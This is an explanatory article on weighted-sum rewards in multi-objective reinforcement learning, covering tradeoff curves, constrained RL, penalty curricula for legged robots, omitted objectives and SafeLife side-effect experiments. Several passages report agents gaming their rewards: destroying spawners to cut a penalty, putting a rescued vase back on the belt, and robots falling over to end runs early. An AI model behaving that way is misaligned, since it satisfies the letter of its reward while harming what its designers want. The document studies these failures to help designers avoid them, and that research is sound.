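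An example that Lu and colleagues use throughout their paper is small enough to work out by hand. It has two states with two actions each, and whatever the agent does, it has an even chance of staying where it is or moving to the other state. With a discount factor of 0.5, the four deterministic policies earn these returns from the first state:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | First objective | Second objective | Best when the weight λ on the second objective is |
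|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | a | 12.5 | 2 | below 1 |
| b | b | 10 | 2.5 | never |
| a | a | 6.5 | 8 | between 1 and 5 |
| a | b | 4 | 8.5 | above 5 |

All four policies are Pareto-optimal if the agent can't randomise. But an agent that always chooses action a in the second state, and chooses action a in the first state with probability 5/12, averages (10, 4.5). This beats the second policy's (10, 2.5), because that policy lies where the tradeoff curve bends inward and randomising makes better outcomes possible.

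The third policy is a compromise, and a wide range of weights selects it. A polytope's tradeoff curve can have many corners between its ends, and when they are close together, changing the weight moves the agent in small steps. But randomising doesn't add corners. If the curve's only corners are its two ends, it is a straight line.

### Why a fixed weight still selects a corner

The convexity result describes what an agent can achieve, not what a weighted sum leads it to do. Once the designer fixes the weights, the agent faces an ordinary problem with one reward. According to the 2014 survey, every such problem has a deterministic optimal policy, so the agent never needs to randomise to get the highest possible score.

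For the robot in the corridor, randomising turns the inward-bending curve into the straight line S = 1 − T, but the agent still flips between the ends at λ = 1. At exactly that weight, the fair coin is optimal, but so are full speed every day and parking every day, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of the three.

Qiu and colleagues give an even simpler example with one decision and two actions, which earn (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, both actions and every mixture of them score 0.5. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the first action scores 0.494 and the second 0.506, so the best policy takes the second action every time.

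Lu and colleagues defend the weighted sum in principle but reach much the same conclusion about practice. Almost all weights lead to a corner of the polytope. The exceptional weights are hard to find, and a tiny error in them leads back to a corner. Even with exactly the right weights, the algorithm could return any of the tied policies. They fix this by adding a term to the reward that favours randomness. This rounds off the flat sides, so each set of weights has a single best outcome.

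### When a good average is not enough

Suppose the designer finds some other way to make the robot toss a fair coin each morning between driving at full speed and making no deliveries. Its average score is (0.5, 0.5), compared with (0.5, 0.25) for a robot that always drives at half speed. For harms that add up, such as scuffed walls over a year, the coin toss is better because the robot does the same work and causes two thirds of the damage. But the people in the building never get a balanced day, because the robot is either at full speed or not delivering at all.

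The 2014 survey has an example in which the two ways of judging this give different results. One action leads with equal chance to a state that gives rewards of (3, 0) at every step or one that gives (0, 3). The other action always leads to a state that gives (1, 1). The user's satisfaction is the product of the two totals. Ignoring discounting, the first action averages (1.5, 1.5) per step, and the product of those averages is 2.25, compared with 1 for the second action. But in every run of the first action, one total is zero, so the satisfaction is also zero. The survey recommends judging the average when the same user runs the policy many times and the returns accumulate, and judging single runs when each run is for a different person.

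Medical treatment is the standard example of the second kind. Hayes and colleagues note that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicines, and that each patient's benefit comes from their own outcome. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a mixture that uses one policy 65% of the time and another 35%. On average, the mixture beats a deterministic compromise on both objectives, but the paper also notes that many problems may call for more consistent outcomes.

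But judging single runs doesn't always favour moderation. With the daily formula from Mertens and colleagues, a steady dose of 20 scores 0.92, while a coin toss between 0 and 40 averages 0.50. If the work is 50% more toxic, a steady dose of 30 scores 0.08, while a coin toss between 0 and 60 still averages 0.50. The steady dose scores higher than the coin toss when it keeps the worker below the threshold, but lower when it puts the worker above the threshold every day instead of on half of them.

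The period over which harm accumulates matters too. The steady dose of 20 that looks safe on any one day adds up to 600 over a 30-day month, which scores about 0.02 on Mertens and colleagues' monthly formula. They argue that an employer has to watch daily, monthly and long-term exposure together, and that the existing approaches each cover only one of these.

How often the agent randomises also matters. If the robot tosses its coin before every trip, a day with many trips will be fairly balanced, even though the robot makes each trip at full speed or not at all. That could satisfy a limit on breakages per day, but not a limit on speed near children. Before comparing the safety of a mixture with that of a steady compromise, the designer has to decide whether each moment, each day or the long-run average must be acceptable.

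An agent that remembers its past actions can balance its objectives without randomising. If its actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), it can alternate between the first two and earn about 1.5 per step on each objective in every long run. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) shows how the right action can depend on the past. Its fairness score gives the lower of two totals a weight of 0.8 and the higher a weight of 0.2. In its example, an agent has already collected (10, 0) and can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The second option scores higher on the next reward alone, 5 against 2, but the first scores higher on the totals for the whole run, 10 against 7, because it makes up for the earlier imbalance.

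### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no fixed weights produce the required behaviour, but constantly changing weights do. An agent moves between three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and within those limits it should spend as much time as possible in R0.

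The best possible result is for the agent to spend a third of its time in each place. It can achieve this by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two permitted moves.

Now suppose the designer uses a weighted sum that pays 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. (The full formula also subtracts a constant for the required thirds, which doesn't affect the agent's choice.) The weights lead to these results:

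| Weights | Best behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ and λ₂ both below 1 | Return to R0 as often as possible | Half the time in R0, so R1, R2 or both get less than a third |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R1 | No time in R0 or R2 |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R2 | No time in R0 or R1 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Anything | Every policy ties |

In the first row, the agent can't spend more than half its time in R0, because it has to leave after each step there. The remaining half isn't enough to give R1 and R2 a third each. If R1 or R2 has a higher weight than the other, the agent alternates between that one and R0 and never visits the other.

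When both weights are exactly 1, the agent earns 1 at every step wherever it is, so the coin-tossing policy gets the maximum score, but so does a policy that stays in R1 forever. A deterministic agent with memory could also meet the requirement exactly by repeating the cycle R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, but the reward doesn't favour this policy either, so allowing it doesn't help.

### Why the right weights don't give the right policy

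Optimisation theory has a standard method for turning required levels into weights, and in one sense it works perfectly here. For any pair of weights that aren't negative, we can find the highest score an agent can get from

(share of time in R0) + λ₁(share in R1 − 1/3) + λ₂(share in R2 − 1/3).

If a policy meets both requirements, neither bracket is negative, so its score is at least its share of time in R0. The highest score is therefore an upper limit on the share of time any such policy can spend in R0. This limit is 1/2 when both weights are 0, 5/12 when they are 0.5, 1/3 when they are 1, and 2/3 when they are 2. No choice of weights gives a limit below 1/3.

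The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest such limit and the best value the agent can achieve. Here it is zero, because the coin-tossing policy spends a third of its time in R0. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the gap is always zero for constrained reinforcement learning problems like this one. Even so, finding the right weights and training an agent on them may not be enough.

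But a zero gap only guarantees the right *value*. Using weights of 1, we can prove that no acceptable policy can spend more than a third of its time in R0, but we can't tell which policy reaches that figure, since every policy scores 1/3 at those weights. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every policy that solves the constrained problem is among those that score highest at the right weights. If only one policy scores highest, it must be the right one. If several tie, finding the right one can be as hard as the original problem.

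They expect ties to be common. The earlier point about corners implies that, at any fixed weights, some deterministic policy is optimal. Constrained problems often need a randomised policy, and if that policy is also optimal at the right weights, it must tie with the deterministic one.

### Changing the weights while the agent works

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid the problem by continually adjusting the weights while the agent runs. They first train a policy that takes the weights as an input, so that it learns the best behaviour for each setting. Their algorithm then raises the weight for a place the agent has visited too little and lowers it when the agent has visited more than required.

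In their test on the monitoring problem, the algorithm adjusted the weights after every ten steps, 1,000 times in all. When λ₁ was below 1, the agent left R1 at the first opportunity. When λ₁ rose above 1 and above λ₂, the agent stayed there with probability 1. One such switch came at the 989th adjustment, when λ₁ passed 1. The agent's policy was always extreme, and none of the ten-step periods had the required balance, but over all the periods the agent spent an average of a third of its time in R1.

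The weights work as a memory. λ₁ is a running total of how far the agent has fallen behind its quota for R1, multiplied by a constant and kept from going below zero. The agent neglects R1 until the shortfall is large enough to trigger a switch, then pursues R1 until it has caught up.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this procedure meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1, and that the main objective comes within a fixed margin of the best possible value. Smaller adjustments to the weights shrink this margin. The proof assumes that the rewards are bounded, that some policy exceeds every requirement, and that the rewards the agent collects between adjustments are an unbiased estimate of its policy's long-run average.

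The guarantee applies to an agent whose weights keep changing, so a developer can't stop the process and keep the latest policy. Many existing methods adjust the weights during training while gradually changing the policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran one of these on the monitoring problem for 400,000 periods, and it was still switching between extremes near the end. λ₁ passed 1 at around period 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000, because it had to relearn how to stay in R1. A developer who stopped training at either point would have an agent that almost never stays in R1 or one that almost never leaves. The method met the requirement on average, but with longer stretches of neglect than the researchers' own method.

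Averaging all the policies from the run would also give the right behaviour. But averaging their neural networks' parameters doesn't average what the policies do, and storing every network to choose among them at random is impractical.

They also tested their own method on a larger problem, in which an agent moving around a square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs met all four requirements. Each run lasted 200,000 steps, which gave the agent plenty of time to make up for periods of neglect. That suits a patrol robot that can return to a region later, but it would not suit a limit on serious injuries, because later caution can't undo them.

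## Other causes of one-sided behaviour and how to tell them apart

A delivery robot may stay parked for reasons other than an inward-bending tradeoff curve. Even when the curve bulges outward, some weights make one of its endpoints the best choice. The robot may also have stopped learning before it found a better policy, or its reward may leave out the thing it seems to neglect. Designers need to identify the cause because changing the weights fixes only some of these problems.

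### A weight outside the useful range

On the outward-bulging curve S = 1 − T², the agent stays at T = 1 for any safety weight λ up to 1/2, because it gains at most two units of safety for each unit of task performance it gives up. A designer who tries λ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gets four identical agents, although λ = 1 would have produced the compromise T = 0.5, S = 0.75.

Searching over a wide range can be just as misleading if the weights are too far apart. In the delivery robot's table, Rush is best when λ is below 3, Steady between 3 and 6, and Parked above 6. Designers often search in powers of ten, and weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 would give Rush, Rush, Parked and Parked. The jump from Rush to Parked looks like the flip that an inward bend produces, but a weight between 3 and 6 would have given Steady.

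Without retraining, the designer can estimate how many deliveries the robot must give up to prevent each breakage. Suppose a slightly lower speed limit means six fewer parcels delivered a day and two fewer breakages. That is three parcels per breakage, so λ has to exceed 3 before the slower policy scores higher. On an outward-bulging curve, each further breakage prevented means giving up more parcels than the last, so a weight just above the starting ratio makes the robot only a little safer. On an inward-bending curve, preventing the first breakage means giving up the most parcels, so a weight high enough to justify that step also justifies all the rest.

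### Objectives on different scales

Weights that look balanced can be far outside the useful range if the objectives have different units. Suppose the designer records damage in euros, at about €100 per breakage, and gives one parcel and one euro the same weight. Each breakage then cancels the reward from about 100 deliveries, and the robot stays parked. To get Steady, the designer would need a weight between 0.03 and 0.06 per euro. A sweep from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 skips that range, producing Rush at 0 and Parked at the other ten values.

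In their 2018 paper on human-aligned AI, Vamplew and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never starts its engine. A car that never moves causes no accidents, and if the reward values for safety are much larger than those for progress, the risk of any journey outweighs the progress it would make.

A term's effect depends on how often it applies as well as its size. A penalty of 0.01 applied 50 times a second adds up to 30 points a minute. *Shape Your Body* (2026), which describes a reward for training walking robots of different shapes, uses a coefficient of 0.0001 for the penalty on abrupt acceleration and 3 for the penalty on step timing. The acceleration penalty squares the acceleration, which can be a large number, so you can't tell much from the coefficients alone about which term matters more. The reward also averages some terms over a robot's joints or feet, to keep the scales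 consistent between robots with different numbers of them.

To put the objectives on a common scale, the designer can divide each by the difference between its values at the two ends of the curve. For the delivery robot, these differences are 42 parcels and 10 breakages. After this scaling, the two ends always have equal reward at a weight of 1, which is 42/10 = 4.2 parcels per breakage in the original units.

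The weight where the two ends tie is a good one to try first, because any outcome above the straight line between them beats both at that weight. At 4.2, for example, Parked and Rush both score 0 and Steady scores 7.2. If every outcome is on or below the line, nothing beats the ends at this weight or, by the earlier proof, at any other.

### Equal steps in weight, unequal steps in behaviour

Even within the useful range, equal changes in the weight can have unequal effects. On S = 1 − T², the best T is 1/(2λ), so raising λ from 0.5 to 1 halves the agent's work, while raising it from 5 to 5.5 only reduces T from 0.10 to 0.09.

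Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, studied this mismatch and proposed a way to correct it. They give one objective a weight of w and the other 1 − w, and measure how far the best outcome moves along the tradeoff curve for each small change in w. In the simplest case, the agent makes a single decision and pays a small penalty, of strength β, for departing from a reference policy. Suppose one action earns 1 on the first objective, the other earns 1 on the second, and the reference policy tosses a fair coin. Their formula then gives the probability of the first action as

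1 / (1 + e^(−(2w − 1)/β)).

With β = 0.1, this probability is 2% at w = 0.3, 12% at 0.4, 50% at 0.5, 88% at 0.6 and 98% at 0.7. Most of the change happens between w = 0.4 and w = 0.6. With β = 0.02, the probability rises from below 0.01% to above 99.99% over the same range. A designer who tested weights in steps of 0.2 would see the agent switch from one extreme to the other, although every mixture in between is best at some weight.

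SURF chooses weights to space outcomes evenly along the curve. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a policy for each one and measures the distances between neighbouring outcomes. It adds up these distances to estimate how far along the curve each weight's outcome lies. It then picks new weights that should divide the curve into equal lengths, continues training from the previous policies and repeats the process.

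Jiang and colleagues compared SURF with evenly spaced weights, using the same amount of training for both. They divided the largest gap between neighbouring outcomes by the smallest, so a perfectly even spread would score 1:

| Task | Evenly spaced weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 17.16 | 1.45 |
| Fishwood (catching fish or collecting wood) | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| Mountain Car | 74.96 | 3.75 |
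| Summarising Reddit posts with a small language model | 5.89 | 2.93 |

In Deep Sea Treasure, SURF also more than doubled the hypervolume, so the evenly spaced weights had missed valuable parts of the curve. In Fishwood, the hypervolumes were almost equal, so evenly spaced weights would have been good enough. The language-model result is noisy, with a standard deviation of 5.35 on SURF's value of 2.93. A steadier measure, the spread of the gaps relative to their average, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

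These results apply to compromises that some weight can reach. SURF's theory assumes that every Pareto-optimal outcome is best at some weight, and in reinforcement learning the penalty for departing from the reference policy makes this true. The Deep Sea Treasure test comes from the library whose default is the outward-bulging version, so it probably isn't evidence about the original treasure values. With linear weights, SURF can reveal that an apparent flip is a steep, continuous change, but it can't select a compromise where the Pareto front bends inward.

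### Training that settles too early

So far, we have assumed that the agent finds the best policy for its reward. Often it doesn't, and a penalty can be the reason. An untrained robot moves badly, so it incurs penalties for jerky movement and wasted energy long before it receives any reward for the task. Standing still avoids these penalties immediately. Once the robot has learned to stand still, it no longer gets the experience it needs to learn to walk.

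One version of the Mountain Car game makes this easy to check. The car earns a bonus for reaching the top of the hill and loses points for using its engine. According to the *MountainCarContinuous v0* page for Gym, a widely used set of test problems, an agent that doesn't reach the target soon enough will learn that it's better not to move. A parked car scores 0, while the page's standard for solving the task is 90. Staying parked is therefore far from the best policy for the car's own reward, whatever the shape of the tradeoff curve.

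*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in training ANYmal, a dog-sized four-legged robot. Low penalties on joint force and speed led to unnatural movement, and high penalties led to standing. The paper describes standing as a good *local minimum* of the cost, meaning that small changes to the policy raise the cost even if a very different policy would lower it.

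To solve this, they multiplied every penalty by a factor that started at 0.3 and rose towards 1 during training, while the task term kept its full weight. At each iteration they raised the factor to the power 0.997, which brings it to 0.5 after about 184 iterations and 0.9 after about 811. The robot learned to move while the penalties were small, then refined its gait as they grew. The physical robot reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record.

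Robotics researchers still use this approach. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the agent could learn to stand still and ignore the reward for following speed commands. To prevent this, it increases the penalty factor from 0 to 1. In *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to walk and handle objects, the penalties start at zero and grow as the robot passes harder levels. *Shape Your Body* also multiplies its penalties by a factor between 0 and 1, and doesn't let the main part of the reward fall below zero. Without such a floor, a robot that loses points at every step could raise its total by falling over to end the run early.

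None of this shows by itself that the standing robots had failed to maximise their reward. For that, someone has to compare scores under the same final weights. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, did so with a reward of the form

(1 − w) × task + w × behaviour,

where the behaviour term covers things like smooth movement and low effort. One group of agents trained on this reward from the start. The other trained on the task alone until its performance levelled off, and then w rose gradually to its final value. On four tasks for simulated robot arms, with a final w of 0.25, the success rate was 62.1% for the first group and 97.6% for the second. The weighted reward also rose, from 0.282 to 0.349. By the standard of the very reward they were trying to maximise, the first group had settled for worse policies than they could have learned.

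When the final w was 0.75, both groups ended with success rates near 0%. The second group had learned the tasks before the behaviour term was introduced, so a failure to discover how to do them can't explain the result. Most likely, giving up on the task scores higher at that weight, but confirming this would require comparing the weighted rewards.

A higher success rate doesn't always mean that training has improved, either. When Freitag and colleagues tested two algorithms on a mobile robot, one did as well or better at the task with the two-stage method but earned slightly less weighted reward, mostly because the ordinary version took smaller actions and its runs lasted slightly longer. Learning the task first can also leave an agent stuck at the task end of an inward-bending curve when the safe end scores higher, for the same reason that gradient descent got stuck in the earlier example.

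### An objective missing from the reward

Leaving an objective out of the reward gives it a weight of zero. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment for the website Edge, that when the goal depends on only some of a system's variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

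Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's reward includes only some of them. All the attributes share a limited budget, so increasing one leaves less for the others, and each has a minimum value. If the reward always rises with the attributes it includes, and the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

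The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in the final state, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the reward, and score higher, so that state couldn't have been final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer values their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the reward includes all four with equal weights, the system reaches 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the reward includes only revenue and engagement, again with equal weights, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system reaches about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The tradeoff surface bulges outward, so its shape doesn't cause this one-sided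 result. Changing the balance between revenue and engagement wouldn't raise diversity or well-being, because neither would have any weight in the reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that an outcome may not be bad just because an omitted attribute is at its minimum. Their second theorem gives the exact condition under which optimising *any* incomplete reward eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that much utility is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world too much in any direction has to end in something impossible or undesirable.

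They also give conditions that are enough to guarantee this:

- As an attribute grows, the value of spending more of the budget on it doesn't rise, and eventually shrinks to zero.
- The attributes contribute separately to both utility and cost.
- The cost of an extra unit never falls below some positive amount.

The theorem doesn't apply to an omitted objective that doesn't compete with the others. If a robot can drive quietly without using more time or energy, a reward without a term for noise doesn't push it to be loud. When objectives compete and a designer can't list them all, the paper shows that a robot can still be useful if it keeps the unlisted attributes constant. Periodically revising the reward can also work, under further assumptions about how efficiently and quickly the robot changes things.

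A small error in a reward can do similar damage even when the reward omits nothing. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a goal worth a large reward M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The designer mistakenly also gives a reward of M/20 for being in an intermediate state on the way to the goal. The agent gets a higher average reward by staying in the intermediate state forever, so it never continues to the goal.

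### A test with a hand-built compromise

The quickest way to tell these causes apart is to use the reward to score a policy that the designer would have preferred. *Machine Learning Yearning*, Andrew Ng's guide to building machine-learning systems, describes a general version called the Optimization Verification test. In its translation example, a program searches for the highest-scoring translation and returns a bad one. If a good human translation scores higher than the program's, the search is at fault; otherwise, the scoring is.

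With two objectives, a designer can also check whether a different weight would help. Suppose the delivery robot trains at λ = 5 and stays parked, for a score of 0. The designer then writes a simple policy that drives at moderate speed and stops when people are close. It averages 24 parcels and 4 breakages a day, so at λ = 5 it scores 24 − 20 = 4. That is better than 0, so training failed. The designer should raise the penalties to full strength only after the robot has learned the task, or start training from the hand-written policy.

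At λ = 8, the hand-built policy scores 24 − 32 = −8, so staying parked, which scores 0, is better under that reward. The designer can then compare the hand-built policy with the line joining the two extremes, parking and rushing. Rushing delivers 42 parcels with 10 breakages, so the line gives 16.8 parcels at 4 breakages. The hand-built policy delivers 24 parcels with the same breakages, so there is a weight at which it scores higher than both extremes. The designer can start at λ = 4.2, where parking and rushing score the same.

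Suppose instead that the hand-built policy delivers only 14 parcels with 5 breakages. The line gives 21 parcels at 5 breakages, so no weight will select this policy. But the curve might still bulge outward, because another policy may deliver more than 21 parcels with the same number of breakages. To find out, the designer can train an agent to deliver as many parcels as possible with at most 5 breakages. If a well-trained agent reaches only 18, that is good evidence that the curve bends inward. If it reaches 25, some weight will produce a compromise.

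That compromise may not be the one the designer tested. A policy with 32 parcels and 7 breakages is above the line between the ends, which gives 29.4 parcels at 7 breakages, and it beats both ends at λ = 4.2. But Steady scores higher at that weight, and at every other weight either Steady or Rush beats the policy. A designer who wants that exact balance can't get it from the weighted sum.

The test depends on good measurements of the ends. If the agent trained without a penalty had learned to deliver only 30 parcels with its 10 breakages, the line would give 15 parcels at 5 breakages instead of 21, and the policy that delivers 18 would seem to be above the line. All the policies also need the same starting conditions and discount factor, and enough runs that chance can't explain the differences between their scores.

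A missing objective needs a separate check, because the test compares only the quantities the designer measures. The designer can compute the reward for two recorded runs that differ only in the neglected quantity. If the rewards are equal, changing the weights on the existing terms will not make the better run score higher.

| Cause | Sign | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Inward-bending curve | Even the best policy at a middle level of harm is below the line between the ends | Change the form of the reward |
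| Weight outside the useful range | A compromise loses at the current weight but is above the line | Start at the weight where the ends tie and search on both sides |
| Mismatched scales | One term's total is far larger than the other's, although the weights look balanced | Divide each objective by its range between the ends |
| Steps in weight too coarse | Neighbouring weights give opposite ends, but a compromise is above the line | Try weights between them, or use SURF |
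| Failed training | A compromise beats the trained policy at the weight in use | Teach the task first and raise the penalties gradually |
| Missing objective | The reward stays the same when the neglected quantity gets worse | Add a term for it, or limit how far the agent may change it |

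## Penalty weights in simulated agents, robots and driving

Several research groups have trained agents on the same task with different penalty weights. Many of these agents did the task recklessly or stopped doing it altogether. In most of the published cases, the numbers suggest that this happened because training settled too early, the penalty measured the wrong thing, or the weights were too far apart, rather than because the tradeoff curve bends inward, which would produce the same behavior.

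### Side effects in SafeLife

SafeLife, presented in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), is a game that tests whether an agent can do a job without damaging its surroundings. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove the cells next to it. It earns points for filling blue squares with living cells in pattern creation, clearing red cells in pattern removal, and reaching the exit in navigation.

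Fragile green patterns are often in the agent's way. The task reward doesn't count them, so the agent can trample them without penalty. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing random yellow cells, so yellow patterns soon grow back if the agent disturbs them.

The benchmark measures side effects by comparing the green patterns at the end of a run with what they would have looked like if the agent had done nothing. The agent doesn't see this measure during training, because the aim is to find methods that also prevent harms the designer hasn't thought of. Wainwright and Eckersley instead tried a simple penalty, in which the agent loses λ points when a cell changes from its starting state and gets them back if the cell returns to it. The penalty covers cells of every colour, except the agent's own cell and its goals.

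Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, the benchmark's web page, combines the results into one score:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − steps/1000) − 200 × side effects

Reward and side effects are fractions between 0 and 1. A perfect agent scores nearly 100 and an agent that does nothing scores 0.

### An abrupt switch in pattern removal

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a series of training runs at different values of the penalty weight λ. In the pattern removal task, small penalties barely changed performance or side effects. Once λ passed about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to nearly zero because the agents had stopped attempting the task. Safety improved only after performance had fallen, so both were poor during the transition.

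An inward-bending curve could explain the jump, but it can't explain results that are worse on both counts, because an agent that maximises the sum never chooses a policy when another is better on both. Either the agents in the transition hadn't found the best policy for their reward, or their penalty didn't measure the same damage as the benchmark.

Good evidence supports the second explanation. In the 2019 experiments on pattern removal with spawners, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 reduced damage to the green patterns slightly, from 0.28 to 0.23, but raised disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. It also lengthened the average run from 131 steps to 988. Spawners constantly change cells from their starting state, so an agent can reduce its penalty by destroying the spawners. Wainwright and Eckersley observed that penalised agents tended to do this rather than let new patterns appear.

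Human play offers a test similar to the earlier one with a hand-built compromise. According to Partnership on AI, people with some practice can score in the low to mid 90s. A score of 92 requires at least 89% of the available reward and side effects of no more than 4%, however well the player does on everything else. Policies near the top right of the tradeoff plot therefore exist and the true curve bulges far outward, so the abrupt switch came from the penalty and the training.

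### Gradual results on quieter levels

Wainwright and Eckersley's own results are more gradual, at least on levels without spawners. Each cell in this table gives the fraction of the task completed, then the side effects on green patterns.

| λ | Creation, no spawners | Removal, no spawners | Creation with spawners | Removal with spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48, 0.35 | 0.76, 0.27 | 0.48, 0.27 | 0.76, 0.28 |
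| 0.5 | 0.48, 0.33 | 0.70, 0.21 | 0.39, 0.22 | 0.70, 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.42, 0.21 | 0.70, 0.19 | 0.29, 0.23 | 0.29, 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.26, 0.13 | 0.49, 0.12 | 0.03, 0.07 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.27, 0.13 | 0.53, 0.10 | – | – |

In the removal task without spawners, the penalty weight worked roughly as designers hope, and a middle setting was best. The agent trained at λ = 1 completed 0.70 of the task with side effects of 0.19. A straight line between doing nothing and the unpenalised agent's results gives 0.53 at the same level of side effects. By the benchmark formula, the λ = 1 agent's average results are worth about 36 points, compared with 26 for the unpenalised agent and 31 for the agent trained at λ = 2.

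In creation with spawners, however, the agent at λ = 1 clearly completed much less of the task than the agent at λ = 0.5, with no visible gain in safety. It did slightly more damage, but the results vary so much from level to level that this difference means little.

### Pattern creation and navigation

In the Weights & Biases runs on pattern creation, agents could earn a fairly high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. They all had negative scores, so an agent that did nothing would have scored higher.

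In the 2019 results, the unpenalised agent on levels with spawners earned 36 points for the task and 3 for speed but lost 54 for side effects, a total of about −15. The benchmark score is itself a weighted sum, in which each percentage point of damage cancels about 2.7 points of task reward. An agent that can only create patterns clumsily scores higher by standing still. Inaction beat the trained agents because they were bad at the task, but human scores in the 90s suggest that it is far from the best policy.

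Navigation is the clearest case where changing the penalty weight can't fix the agent's behavior. A safe agent would walk through the robust yellow patterns and avoid the green ones. In the 2019 experiments, a penalty of only 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7%, and 0.2 cut it to 3.4%. Side effects rose from 0.62 to 0.65 and 0.75, respectively. Weights & Biases varied both the discount factor and λ and found that larger penalties tended to reduce the damage, but the damage was still substantial. None of the agents reliably learned to choose the yellow route.

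The penalty itself seems to be the main problem. The green patterns in these levels oscillate and the yellow ones change at random, so cells keep leaving their starting states even if the agent stays away. The penalty includes all of these changes, which makes the few that the agent causes hard to pick out. Wainwright and Eckersley add that the random patterns produce large penalties soon after a level begins, which discourages agents from starting new levels. Since reaching the exit starts a new level, this could also explain why so few agents reached it. The agents also had no memory and often got caught in loops at obstacles, which a different λ would not fix.

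### Choosing the strength of a better penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for penalties that would separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Their agents receive

task reward − β × deviation,

where the deviation measures how far the world is from a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. Their preferred measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it counts as a large deviation. Pushing a box somewhere it can easily be moved back from counts for much less.

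Two of their examples show what the penalty weight β has to balance. In one, an agent can save a little time by walking through a vase, and in the other, it has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose going around the vase loses the agent 2 points, making the omelette earns it 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.5β. The agent spares the vase only if 0.5β is more than 2, and makes the omelette only if 0.5β is less than 50, so β must be between 4 and 100. If going around the vase lost 60 points instead, no β would give both results. The agent would break both the vase and the eggs at a low β, and neither at a high one.

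Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each test environment and kept the value that performed best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. A designer outside a test environment has no such measure for tuning β. Relative reachability did well in all the main environments with the right baseline, but these results are for the best β in each case.

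Some penalties failed even with the best penalty weight β. One of them penalized the agent according to how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. In a puzzle where the agent has to push a box out of its way, pushing it into a corner is quicker, but pushing it aside is safer. Neither push can be completely undone, so both incur the maximum penalty of 1. Raising β lowers the score of both routes equally, so the agent still takes the quicker one whenever it moves the box at all. The safe route loses because the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two pushes, not because of the shape of the tradeoff curve.

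Another penalty led to damage that the agent would otherwise have avoided. The agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Some penalties are based on how far the world differs from one in which the agent did nothing. The vase breaks in that world, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent earned its 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 on this task.

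### Attainable utility preservation

A related method, attainable utility preservation, produced much better results in SafeLife. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue some other goal:

reward = task − λ × |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

Here Q is the return the agent could expect on the other goal after each choice. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, generated that goal automatically, without any information about green patterns. They compared each action with doing nothing at the same moment, so the agent wasn't penalized for everything that had changed since the start.

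They tested final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on an easy version of pattern creation, raising λ gradually during training. At 0.1, the agent kept 98% of the reward that an unpenalised agent earned, with just over half the side effects. At 0.5 it became more conservative, and at 1 and 5 it stopped moving entirely. The intermediate result at 0.5 suggests that the weight has a short useful range, which a test of only 1 and 5 would have missed.

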